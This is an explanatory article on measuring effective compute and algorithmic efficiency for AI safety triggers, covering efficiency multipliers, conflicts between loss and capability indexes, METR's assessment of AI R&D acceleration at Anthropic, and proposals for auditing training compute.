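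The estimate also depends on which models are used. The 6-fold figure comes from the most capable models at each date. Using the highest-quality models instead, which can include smaller and more efficient ones, gives about 9-fold, with a range of 3-fold to 40-fold.

The researchers left out distilled models. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, the larger language model it was distilled from, and took about 3% as much compute to train. By the usual formula, its multiplier would be over 30. But a developer can't use distillation to get the same multiplier on its largest model, because there is no larger model to distill.

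A simpler approach is to pick a score and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls from one model to the next. With few models, the estimate can be far off. The compute needed fell fivefold from Grok 4 to GPT-5 in about a month, which would compound to a 244 million-fold reduction in a year. Epoch AI treats such results as outliers.

The estimates compare as follows, with every rate converted to a saving per year:

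| Source | Evidence | Saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | Fit to past image models | 2.5× | 1.4× to 10× |
| Ho and colleagues | Fit to about 231 language models | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.4× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1× | 1.8× to 2.6× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Index, most capable models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
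| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Index, most efficient models | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| Epoch AI | One author's judgement, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The ranges represent different things. Some are confidence intervals, the one for Gundlach and colleagues covers only the 25% change in steepness, and the last is a personal estimate that the author says might change from day to day. The narrow range for the experiments therefore doesn't make them the most reliable. None of these figures could replace a company's own measurement, because each averages over many developers and a trigger applies to a single model.

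### Compute-equivalent gain

An index covers improvements after pretraining, but it doesn't show how much any one technique contributed. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measure this with the compute-equivalent gain. It works like the efficiency multiplier, but it applies to anything that improves a finished model, such as a web browser or a better prompt:

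1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute *C*, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance of the same model with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that a model without the technique would need to do equally well.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

Davidson and colleagues used results from other papers, without running their own experiments, and looked for cases in which a small model with a technique beat a larger model without it. For example, Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations and training Toolformer took 1.5 × 10^22, so the gain from tools was equivalent to more than 20 times the training compute. This is a lower bound, because a model without tools would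 have to be larger than GPT-3 to match Toolformer on these tests, and nobody knows how much larger.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | more than 20 on facts and mathematics, none on translation | about 0.1% | 1× |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | more than 9 on many tests | none | 10× |
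| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a second model | more than 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200× |
| Agent that plans and revises its code (LATS) | more than 10 on a programming test | none | about 80× |
| Training on examples and ratings from people (InstructGPT) | more than 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | about 0.31% | 1× |

Improving a model after its main training run adds very little one-time compute. Training on human ratings adds 0.31% to the compute and gives a model the instruction-following skill of one trained with thousands of times more. But running costs can be large. Picking the best of 100 answers costs 200 times as much per question, so only users who can afford it benefit. This matters for safety assessments because an attacker with one important question may be willing to pay.

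The gains also vary between tests far more than the gains from pretraining do. Suppose the model in the first example, which has an effective compute of 3.4 × 10^25 operations, gets a technique that is equivalent to nine times as much compute in mathematics but doesn't help in translation. Its effective compute would be about 3 × 10^26 operations for mathematics and unchanged for translation. A company that has to test its model after a fourfold increase in effective compute would have to test it if it used the mathematics estimate, but not if it used the translation estimate.

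Even the 3 × 10^26 figure depends on the two gains multiplying, which they may not do. Davidson and colleagues note that step-by-step reasoning usually helps larger models more, and they found smaller gains when they repeated the estimate with newer models. They do not estimate the combined effect of several techniques. A developer could measure that effect by scoring the finished model with all its tools and prompts in place, but it would need a reference curve for every test.

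Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI cites an estimate that this training raised the effective compute of early reasoning models about 10-fold, as measured on science and mathematics tests. There is little public data on how much compute companies use for post-training, so outsiders can't yet estimate how fast these methods improve.

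Effective compute can't be calculated for some techniques. Davidson and colleagues describe an agent, built on GPT-4, that searches the web, plans a chemical synthesis and sends instructions to laboratory robots. Without the connection to the robots, a language model can't carry out the synthesis, no matter how much compute was used to train it. The ratio *C*′/*C* is therefore undefined, so a trigger based on effective compute would not detect the change, and the company would have to test for the new ability directly.

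## Why different tests give different answers

Whole models, like single techniques, can gain a lot on one test and nothing on another. Pretraining loss and a capability index, the two tests developers rely on most, can even rank the same two models in opposite orders.

Different tests can rank the same two models differently, as they do with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o3. GPT-4.5 came from a larger pretraining run than the models around it, while o3 gained most of its ability from reinforcement learning. According to oaoage, which lists the figures in Kaplan's article, GPT-4.5 has a loss of about 0.876 and o3 about 0.902, so GPT-4.5 is better at predicting text. But o3 scores higher on Anthropic's capability index, with 149 to GPT-4.5's 137.

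### What each test measures

Converting index scores to effective compute requires knowing how many points each doubling of compute adds. Growth rates give a rough estimate. Leading models have gained 16.6 points a year on Epoch AI's index, and Anthropic estimates effective compute growth at 12-fold to 35-fold a year, or 3.6 to 5.1 doublings. Each doubling therefore adds roughly three to five points. The table below uses four points, and for loss it uses the illustrative curve with a floor of 0.6 and *k* = 0.2.

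| Older and newer model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Change in effective compute, by loss | Change in effective compute, by index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal | 130, 140 | about 1× | 5.7× |
| GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904, 0.904 | 127, 142.5 | 1× | 15× |
| GPT-4o, o3 | 0.904, 0.902 | 127, 149 | 1.03× | 45× |
| GPT-4.5, o3 | 0.876, 0.902 | 137, 149 | 0.64× | 8× |

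The conversions are rough because the points-per-doubling rate comes from Epoch AI's index, while the scores come from Anthropic's version. At three or five points per doubling, the last figure would be 16× or 5× instead of 8×. With any of these rates, a developer that tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute would have had to test the newer model in every row if it used the index, and in no row if it used loss.

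Kaplan's Sonnet models are the most useful case for safety policy because Anthropic released them in sequence under its own rules. The middle one, Claude 3.6 Sonnet, scored 133. The index rose ten points over the three releases, while the loss barely changed.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that the gap between GPT-4o and o1 opened after pretraining. That explains the whole table, because in each case loss accurately measures the base model, while the index accurately measures the product, including the effects of everything done after pretraining.

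### How much improves while loss stands still

Kaplan's examples show that ability can rise at constant loss, but he chose them to make that point. Ivanov tried to measure how often it happens. He took every reasoning model with a score on Epoch AI's index and a publicly available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not fit on his machine. The resulting 19 models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have between 8 billion and a trillion parameters.

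He then fitted a simple equation:

index score = *a* + *b* × loss of the base model + *c* × release date

with the loss adjusted for differences in how the models split text. The constant *c* is the quantity of interest. It gives the number of points by which a newer model beats an older one when their base models predict text equally well. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The equation explained 90% of the variation in scores.

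Using Epoch AI's method, he also calculated that the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%. About half of the progress in these models would therefore have happened even if their base models had stopped improving. The result changed when he varied the method, especially when he used only one company's models, but 52% stayed within the error bars each time.

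The release date term in this equation combines several effects, including better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, and gains from training on the outputs of stronger models, which the makers of open models can do but the leading company cannot. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies, especially under a cap on loss, when they could improve models only through post-training and more compute at inference.

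The closed models in Kaplan's examples improved faster. Claude's Sonnet models gained their ten points in about eight months, or 15 points a year, more than twice Ivanov's 6.9. The indexes differ, so the comparison is loose, but there is good reason to expect a gap. Anthropic introduced reasoning between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, while Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models and so starts after that step. His 52% therefore describes steady improvement within one approach to post-training, without the jump that comes when developers find a new approach.

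### A bend in one curve and not in the other

The two tests also give different dates for when progress sped up. Cotra and Denain fitted two joined straight lines to the losses of the 13 models that OpenAI published, leaving out its unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news account.

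A scaling law would predict a slowdown instead. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks by the same fraction each year, so each year's drop in loss is smaller than the last. For example, if the gap starts at 0.30 and shrinks by a fifth each year, the loss falls by 0.06 in the first year, 0.048 in the second and 0.038 in the third.

The change is larger than a factor of seven when converted to effective compute. On the illustrative curve, a fall of 0.022 from a loss of 0.90 corresponds to a 1.5-fold rise in effective compute, or about half a doubling a year before the bend. A fall of 0.156 from the same point corresponds to a 39-fold rise, or more than five doublings a year after the bend. With a floor of 0.5, the rises are 1.3-fold and 12-fold.

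The 1.5-fold rate is itself odd, because Anthropic estimated that raw compute alone grew 4.2-fold a year for leading models. Either OpenAI's pretraining was barely improving, or its test failed to measure the improvement.

The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its first big success, a model code-named Spud, came out around March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research bearing fruit at once. By gw's account, the company then had a backlog of ideas and more chips than its pretraining runs had been using, and it applied both within a few months. gw does not insist that this explanation is right but calls it the one to beat, and faults Cotra and Denain for leaving it out.

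If gw is right, the slope since February combines a real rate of progress with a one-time release of stored-up gains, so extending it into 2027 would be a mistake. There is also too little data after the bend to separate the two.

Capability indexes show the acceleration at a different point. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index began to climb about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. People tend to credit the 2024 change to reinforcement learning and the 2025 change to AI tools that speed up research. Since each company's pace doubled once, nostalgebraist asks why the 2025 change should not be the same event happening at Anthropic a year later.

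For OpenAI, the index bends in 2024 and the loss bends in 2026. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich proposed a reason on 5 December. According to Techkoll, they think models differ in how well they use extra output, meaning the text a model writes while working through a problem. A developer can raise benchmark scores by improving that skill while the base model's loss hardly changes. Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own limits how much output a model can use, so both would reflect such a gain. OpenAI's models have varied over time in how much of their performance came from this skill and how much from the base model, which would make the loss and the indexes bend at different times.

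METR describes the note as a less thoroughly reviewed kind of publication and the idea as one possible explanation. It suggests scoring each model several times with different limits on its output. If the idea is right, a reasoning model would lose most of its lead at a tight limit, and its effective compute would depend on how much text the tester lets it write.

### The text behind the loss

Toby Ord worries about OpenAI's curve because a model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's code better even if it predicts nothing else better. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, adds that the figures may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI's models split text. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but does not rule it out.

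Ivanov measured the loss of his 19 base models on three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), each combining three data sets. All the text was newer than the models' training data, so no model could have seen it. The losses on the three mixtures rose and fell together, and the 52% figure hardly depended on which one he used. He concludes that the choice of code does not matter much.

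That conclusion is stronger for Ivanov's own question than for Ord's. Every model in Ivanov's sample dates from 2025 or 2026, when most developers already trained heavily on code, but Ord is worried about the change since GPT-3.5, released in 2022. Ivanov also found that losses on individual data sets agreed less closely than losses on the mixtures, and OpenAI's test is a single small set.

METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, which is some further evidence of a real change. METR attributes part of the difference between the companies to the years before 2026, when OpenAI's loss stayed flat while Anthropic's kept falling. But Anthropic also tests on its own code, so its results can't rule out Ord's explanation. OpenAI could largely settle the question by testing the same 13 models on ordinary prose.

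The text used for training causes a different problem. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) examined how much of the progress since 2019 came from better training text and how much from better model design. They chose an openly published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models with combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 operations.

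They could not compare these models by loss, because the collections contain different mixes of material and a fixed test set would favour whichever collection resembled it. Instead, they used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, and accepted noisier results.

At 10^19 operations, newer text gave a 12-fold saving in compute and newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold saving. The two gains hardly interacted, and an equation that added them explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the savings multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

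So the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, which trained every model on the same text and compared only the recipes, would have measured the smaller part of the improvement. Patel and Han warn that their larger figure, a 12-fold saving, may depend on model size. A small model can store little of its training text, so it gains a lot from careful selection. A very large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Strict selection also leaves less text, so the model has to train on it many times, which hurts performance. The saving may therefore be smaller in the runs that safety rules are about.

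### Gains that depend on the size of the run

Some methods work better the more compute a developer uses, and others work worse. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls a method scale-dependent if its efficiency multiplier changes with the size of the training run. If a method isn't scale-dependent, a small experiment is enough to find its multiplier, because the multiplier is the same at every size. For a scale-dependent method, a developer needs a curve showing how the multiplier changes with size.

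The Transformer is the best-documented case of a saving that grows with the amount of compute. Forethought, drawing on experiments and extrapolations by Gundlach and colleagues, reports that the Transformer saves about 6-fold over the older LSTM design at 10^15 operations and 28-fold at 10^17. The estimated saving is 91-fold at the amount of compute researchers used when they introduced the Transformer in 2017. Balancing model size against training text as DeepMind recommended in 2022 saves nothing at 10^20 operations and at least tenfold in the largest runs.

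A small example shows where this pattern comes from. Take two methods whose loss approaches the same floor, an old one with a steepness of *k*₁ and a new one with a steepness of *k*₂, and let *C*\* be the compute at which they perform equally well. Setting the two curves equal and solving for the old method's compute gives

multiplier = (compute / *C*\*)^(*k*₂/*k*₁ − 1)

If the steepness rises from 0.15 to 0.18, the exponent is 0.2, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the saving by about 1.6. Suppose the methods are equal at 10^21 operations:

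| Size of the run | Multiplier of the new method |
|---|---|
| 10^21 operations | 1× |
| 10^23 operations | 2.5× |
| 10^25 operations | 6.3× |
| 10^26 operations | 10× |

A company that tried the new method at 10^21 operations would see no benefit and might discard it. Suppose instead that the company tests its models at every fourfold rise in effective compute, and that it last tested a model trained with the old method on 10^25 operations. If it piloted the new method at 10^23 operations, it would forecast that the next model, also trained on 10^25 operations, would have 2.5 times the effective compute of the old one, so it would plan no safety tests. The finished model would actually have 6.3 times the effective compute.

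Researchers disagree about how steep the real curves are. Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture-of-experts models with a constant twofold saving. One later study estimated 7-fold at 10^22 operations and another 20-fold at 10^20. Those two estimates are hard to reconcile, but both teams found that the saving grows with compute. The benefit of filtering the training text may instead shrink as compute grows. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering helps small runs and eventually harms large ones, in line with what Patel and Han suspected.

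Over a long period, the measured rate depends on the scale of compute. Forethought reports a projected saving of 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, given how much compute actually grew, which corresponds to a halving time of about 7 months. For a developer that had stayed at 10^18 operations throughout, the saving would have been 155-fold, with a halving time of about 13 months. Most of that 155-fold saving comes from a single change, the replacement of the LSTM by the Transformer.

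The correct halving time depends on what is being forecast. Davidson is interested in a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI methods so quickly that progress speeds up without more chips. Models of this process depend on *r*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The scenario holds compute fixed, so the 7-month figure would make an explosion look too likely.

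Davidson argues that the correction is small in practice, because he guesses that AI companies update their reference method every few months. In the example above, if compute triples between two measurements, the new method's multiplier rises by a factor of only 1.25. If compute grows ten-million-fold, as it might over a decade, the multiplier rises 25-fold. The two calculations therefore give nearly the same answer for a company that updates its reference often, but not for an economist looking back over ten years.

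Some proposals for an international treaty would limit training runs to 10^24 operations and also ban research into better methods, because the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year. Forethought argues that if most of that fall depended on ever larger runs, progress under a limit would be slower and the ban would be less necessary. It also argues that governments would probably fail if they let compute grow and tried to hold back methods instead. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM so easily that someone would notice.

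Both arguments rest on evidence from pretraining. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning is probably scale-dependent too, since a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reward it. No study has measured this dependence. Designing one is difficult because reinforcement learning comes last, after many other choices, and its main benefit may lie in tasks unlike those in the training set.

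### Catching up and pushing ahead

The highest estimates of progress measure catch-up progress, which is how much less compute a newcomer needs to match what someone else has already done. Frontier progress is the gain that better methods give to the most capable model. If a developer needs 10^25 operations to be the first to reach some score, and the catch-up rate is 60-fold a year, another developer could reach that score a year later with 1.7 × 10^23 operations. This does not imply that the first developer's next model is 60 times as efficient as its last.

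The 60-fold figure is the upper end of a 2025 estimate by Aaron Scher. He compared how much compute successive models needed to reach a given benchmark score, and critics objected to the models he started from. The result depends heavily on the first model to reach the score. Suppose that model used 10^25 operations when a better-run project could have used 3 × 10^24, and a year later a competitor needed 5 × 10^23. The reduction is 20-fold measured from the first model, but it would have been 6-fold measured from the better-run project.

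At three score levels that do not include the disputed models, the drop is still between 16-fold and 26-fold a year, which is well below 60-fold but far above the threefold rate from studies of loss. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the benchmarks, because newer models are more likely to have been trained for the test, to have seen its questions by accident, or to have had reasoning training that the early models lacked. Estimates based on pretraining loss avoid these effects but miss real gains from reasoning.

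A newcomer can also copy published methods and train on a stronger model's answers, which takes far fewer resources than discovering either. The index study found a smaller gap of the same kind, with yearly savings of 6-fold for the most capable models and 9-fold for the most efficient ones.

Agreement between estimates can also mislead. Steven Byrnes, who wrote the forum post about double counting, points out that similar halving times may measure different things. The halving times for image recognition and language are close, at about nine and eight months, but the image and language models improved through different inventions. The language estimate also covers years in which compute grew about a million-fold, so it includes gains that came only with scale. At fixed compute, Forethought's figure for language models is 13 months. If the two fields' budgets had grown at slightly more different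 rates, the estimates would have been further apart and would not have seemed to confirm each other.

### Errors and different questions

If more data or better measurement would make two conflicting figures agree, at least one of them is wrong. Otherwise, they measure different things.

| Disagreement | Would better measurement remove it? | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| o3 is ahead of GPT-4.5 on the index and behind it on loss | No | Two questions: the finished product, or the base model |
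| Efficiency halves compute needs every 7 months or every 13 | Hardly | Two questions: with growing compute, or with fixed compute |
| A pilot run gives a 2.5-fold multiplier and the full run 6.3-fold | Yes, by measuring at full size | An error, if a company uses the pilot figure to decide on safety tests |
| OpenAI's loss bends in 2026 and the indexes do not | Partly, by testing on other text and with limits on output | Unsettled |
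| Catch-up savings of 60-fold a year and frontier savings of 3-fold to 6-fold | Partly, by choosing better starting models | Both an error and two questions |

Developers can reduce errors gradually by updating the reference method, repeating the test on other text and training the comparison models at full size. But they have to choose which question the test should answer before the model exists, because afterwards they will know which answer each question gives. For a safety trigger, the choice depends on the danger. If the concern is what a user could do with a released model, the index fits better, and it would have triggered tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a loss test would not have. If the concern is what a base model might become after training methods that nobody has tried yet, GPT-4.5's lower loss matters more, even though o3 is the better product.

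## Whether outsiders can check a developer's figure

Even if a company chooses its test well, outsiders have to take its word for the result because they can't yet repeat the calculation. When Anthropic reported in 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached the fourfold threshold, it published neither the ratio nor the data behind it.

To work out a model's effective compute, and how much of it came from better methods, a checker needs five things:

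| What the checker needs | Who has it | Likely reason for secrecy | What outsiders use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used to train the model | The developer, and in part any company that rents it chips | Rivals could see what it spends and how fast it is scaling | Guesses from prices, spending and chip supply |
| Reference method: the older recipe's code, data and settings | The developer | Much of the old recipe survives in the new one | Recipes of openly published models |
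| Scaling curve of the reference method | The developer, which paid for the runs | Rivals could forecast what a larger run would gain them | Public curves such as Chinchilla, fitted to other text |
| Test set | The developer | Future models might train on it, and it may contain the company's own code | Public text |
| The base model's score on that test | The developer | It shows how good the company's data and methods are | The loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 |

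Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. Publishing the test set alone would not help much, because loss describes the base model before post-training, and companies like Anthropic and OpenAI sell access only to the finished product. Outsiders can run the test on models that anyone can download, as Ivanov did.

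### Guessing the operations

Outsiders have put the most work into estimating operations, but Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, made the same point on X and said that most of the year's Claude models had used fewer than 10^26 operations, often far fewer.

Anthropic had corrected such a guess before. In March 2025, the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog a note from a writer whom the company had contacted after he published an article. Anthropic told the writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At Heim and Koessler's price of $7 million per 10^25 operations, $30 million would pay for about 4 × 10^25 operations.

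Vladimir Nesov, who posts compute estimates on the forum LessWrong, explained how he might have gone wrong in a comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). He had put the original training of Claude's Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26 operations. His method works backwards from what Anthropic charges. The price and a plausible profit margin suggest how much computation each answer takes, and therefore how many parameters the model uses per token. He then assumes that the developer chose an efficient amount of training text for a model of that size. After Anthropic's statement, he changed nearly every input:

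| Assumption | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter used | 120 | 60 |
| Share of the chips' top speed reached when serving users | 0.6 to 0.7 | about 0.4 |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Size of the training cluster | 50,000 H100 chips | 25,000 H100 chips |
| Operations, by the formula 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

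The figure in the last row fell by a factor of four. In this method, operations grow with the square of model size, because a larger model also gets more text, so a 1.4-fold overestimate of size becomes a twofold overestimate of operations. Halving the text per parameter lowers the figure by another factor of two. Nesov's new inputs are no better supported than the old ones, since he picked them to agree with a single sentence from Anthropic. Outsiders can't check that sentence either, because it did not name the models, and Nesov points out that the word "most" in it leaves room for the largest ones to have used more than 10^26.

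Other researchers start with a whole company's spending or chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) converts OpenAI's spending into operations by guessing which chips the company used, how busy they were and what they cost. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the computing power each developer uses, which differs from what it owns because some developers rent most of their chips and others share a parent company's. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI called an earlier set of these estimates more tentative than its usual data. Even a perfect company total would not show how much went into one model and how much into experiments.

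It is also unclear which operations to include. When the EU was drafting its AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI, so it hardly mattered whether an estimate covered the rest. Developers now also use a lot of compute for artificial training data, distillation and reinforcement learning. backslashN reports that, according to a clarification on X, Anthropic's statement also covers post-training, which makes the low figures more surprising.

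If outsiders overestimate the operations a model used, they will underestimate its efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the compute needed to reach a given score fell about 6-fold a year. If researchers repeated that study with two years of data and overestimated the newest models' compute by a factor of four, but not the oldest models', a true reduction of 12-fold a year would look like 6-fold. Since Anthropic's correction concerns recent models, outside estimates of recent efficiency gains may well be too low, at least for Claude.

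### Loss curves without a compute axis

The loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published supply the last item on the checker's list. Loss figures are useful for checking a safety trigger because the developer compares its new model with the last one it tested. If the developer calculates effective compute from loss, the increase between the two models depends only on their losses and on the floor and steepness (*k*) of the reference curve. A checker with these figures could tell whether a fourfold rule applied without knowing how much compute either model had used.

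Outsiders lack the curve that relates loss to effective compute. Anthropic's strongest released model, Claude Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237, and its best internal model in November had a loss of 0.225. If *k* is 0.2 and the floor is 0.15, effective compute rose 2.1-fold between them, which is below a fourfold trigger. If the floor is 0.20, it rose 7.1-fold. Anthropic can narrow down the floor with its own reference runs, but the published figures are compatible with either value.

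A checker also needs the number of training operations to calculate the efficiency multiplier. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham could plot OpenAI's losses only against release dates, and Anthropic's published curve is also plotted over time. If the November model took twice as many operations as Fable 5.2, its method was 1.05 or 3.6 times as efficient, depending on the floor. If it took the same number, the multiplier is 2.1 or 7.1.

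The chart doesn't show compute, so people can explain the same points in very different ways. gw attributes OpenAI's steep fall in loss partly to larger runs on chips it already had, while others attribute it to faster research. Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 5.5 benefited from new training methods and that Fable 5.2 is the earlier Fable 5 after more pretraining. He may be right, but the chart doesn't show whether a low loss came from a better method or a longer run.

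### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had far better evidence because it worked inside Anthropic. It studied how much AI systems were speeding up Anthropic's research, a question closely related to effective compute and central to the policy's threshold of a doubled pace of progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

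Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of the data it saw, which included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each area, benchmark scores of unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. METR therefore had the compute figures that outsiders have been guessing at.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its calculation used Anthropic's capability index, whose scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

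Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others are. METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The public can check some of this. Kaplan has since published index scores for Anthropic's models, including three internal ones, so anyone can fit lines to them and see whether the slope roughly doubles. Outsiders can't check the 80% in the same way, because it depends on what METR's staff learned from documents and interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information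 that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The redactions therefore matter more than they would if the evidence had pointed clearly one way, because the conclusion depends on judgement and readers can't tell whether they would have judged the evidence the same way.

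Through its access, METR learned something that readers of Anthropic's public documents could not have known. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the company had exceeded a factor of two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

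Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate, but they lead readers to different conclusions when the threshold is two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought after reading the assessment that the threshold for dramatic acceleration looked already crossed. So an outside team with eleven weeks of access could show that the figure was close to the threshold, but could not determine which side it was on.

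### Auditing the computers

An auditor can check the number of operations much more reliably than the pace of research, because chips can be traced through their owners, locations and electricity bills. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a system of such checks that would let companies prove they have slowed down by moving chips from improving AI to other uses. In their example, the share of a company's computing power used to improve its models falls from 66% to 20%.

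Each company would keep a database of everything its chips do. An entry for a training job would record who started it, the type of chip, the time, the chip-hours, and where to find the code and data it used. Staff would convert the chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would verify them.

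The company would also publish descriptions of, say, 30 of the jobs it had labelled harmless, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute labelled harmless went to improving models, and a reader could recognise such a job from its description, the chance of at least one appearing in the sample would be 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be 45%. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a company could run research on chips outside the database or mislabel its projects. They think an audit with further measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if the company tried to cheat.

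An auditor who found that a model had used 56 million H100-hours could estimate that it took about 10^26 operations, assuming the chips averaged half their top speed. The auditor would still need to check that speed, but the training software records it. This would be a great improvement on estimates that change by a factor of four after a sentence from the developer.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, describes an earlier design for checking individual training runs. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep a record of each run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model, and an inspector could repeat short stretches of the training to check whether the recorded run produced the weights on the chip. Governments would track chip sales so that no one could train a large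 model on hardware the inspectors didn't know about.

Checks like these could establish what a company ran and how many operations it took, but not the efficiency multiplier. The multiplier depends on how much compute the old method would have needed to match the new model, and that training run never happened. An auditor could confirm the exact operation counts for GPT-5 and Grok 4 without learning that the two models perform about equally well.

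But Dean and Larsen's database would point to the code and data for every training job. An auditor with permission to use them could train small models with the old and new methods and compare them, as developers do themselves. This would catch poor tuning of the reference method, which is one of the easier ways to get the multiplier wrong. It would miss savings that appear only in large runs, and repeating a reference run of 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's price.

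### The case for secrecy

Developers answer that outsiders want the same evidence a competitor would need. An efficient training recipe lets anyone who has it train a given model with fewer chips. Secrecy protects developers' commercial interests, but there is also a safety argument for it. Plan A, a proposal for international control of AI, would make advances in training methods public, on the assumption that governments could monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. backslashN worries that if leading models need less compute than people thought, smaller clusters outside the monitoring would become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed.

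Nesov is less alarmed. He guesses that training Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods developed since then cut the compute needed to a third, so training an equally good model now would take 10^26. That would occupy 26,000 H100 chips for about three months, and an installation of that size is still large to hide. But he estimated Fable 5's compute with the kind of reasoning that had just misled him about Opus.

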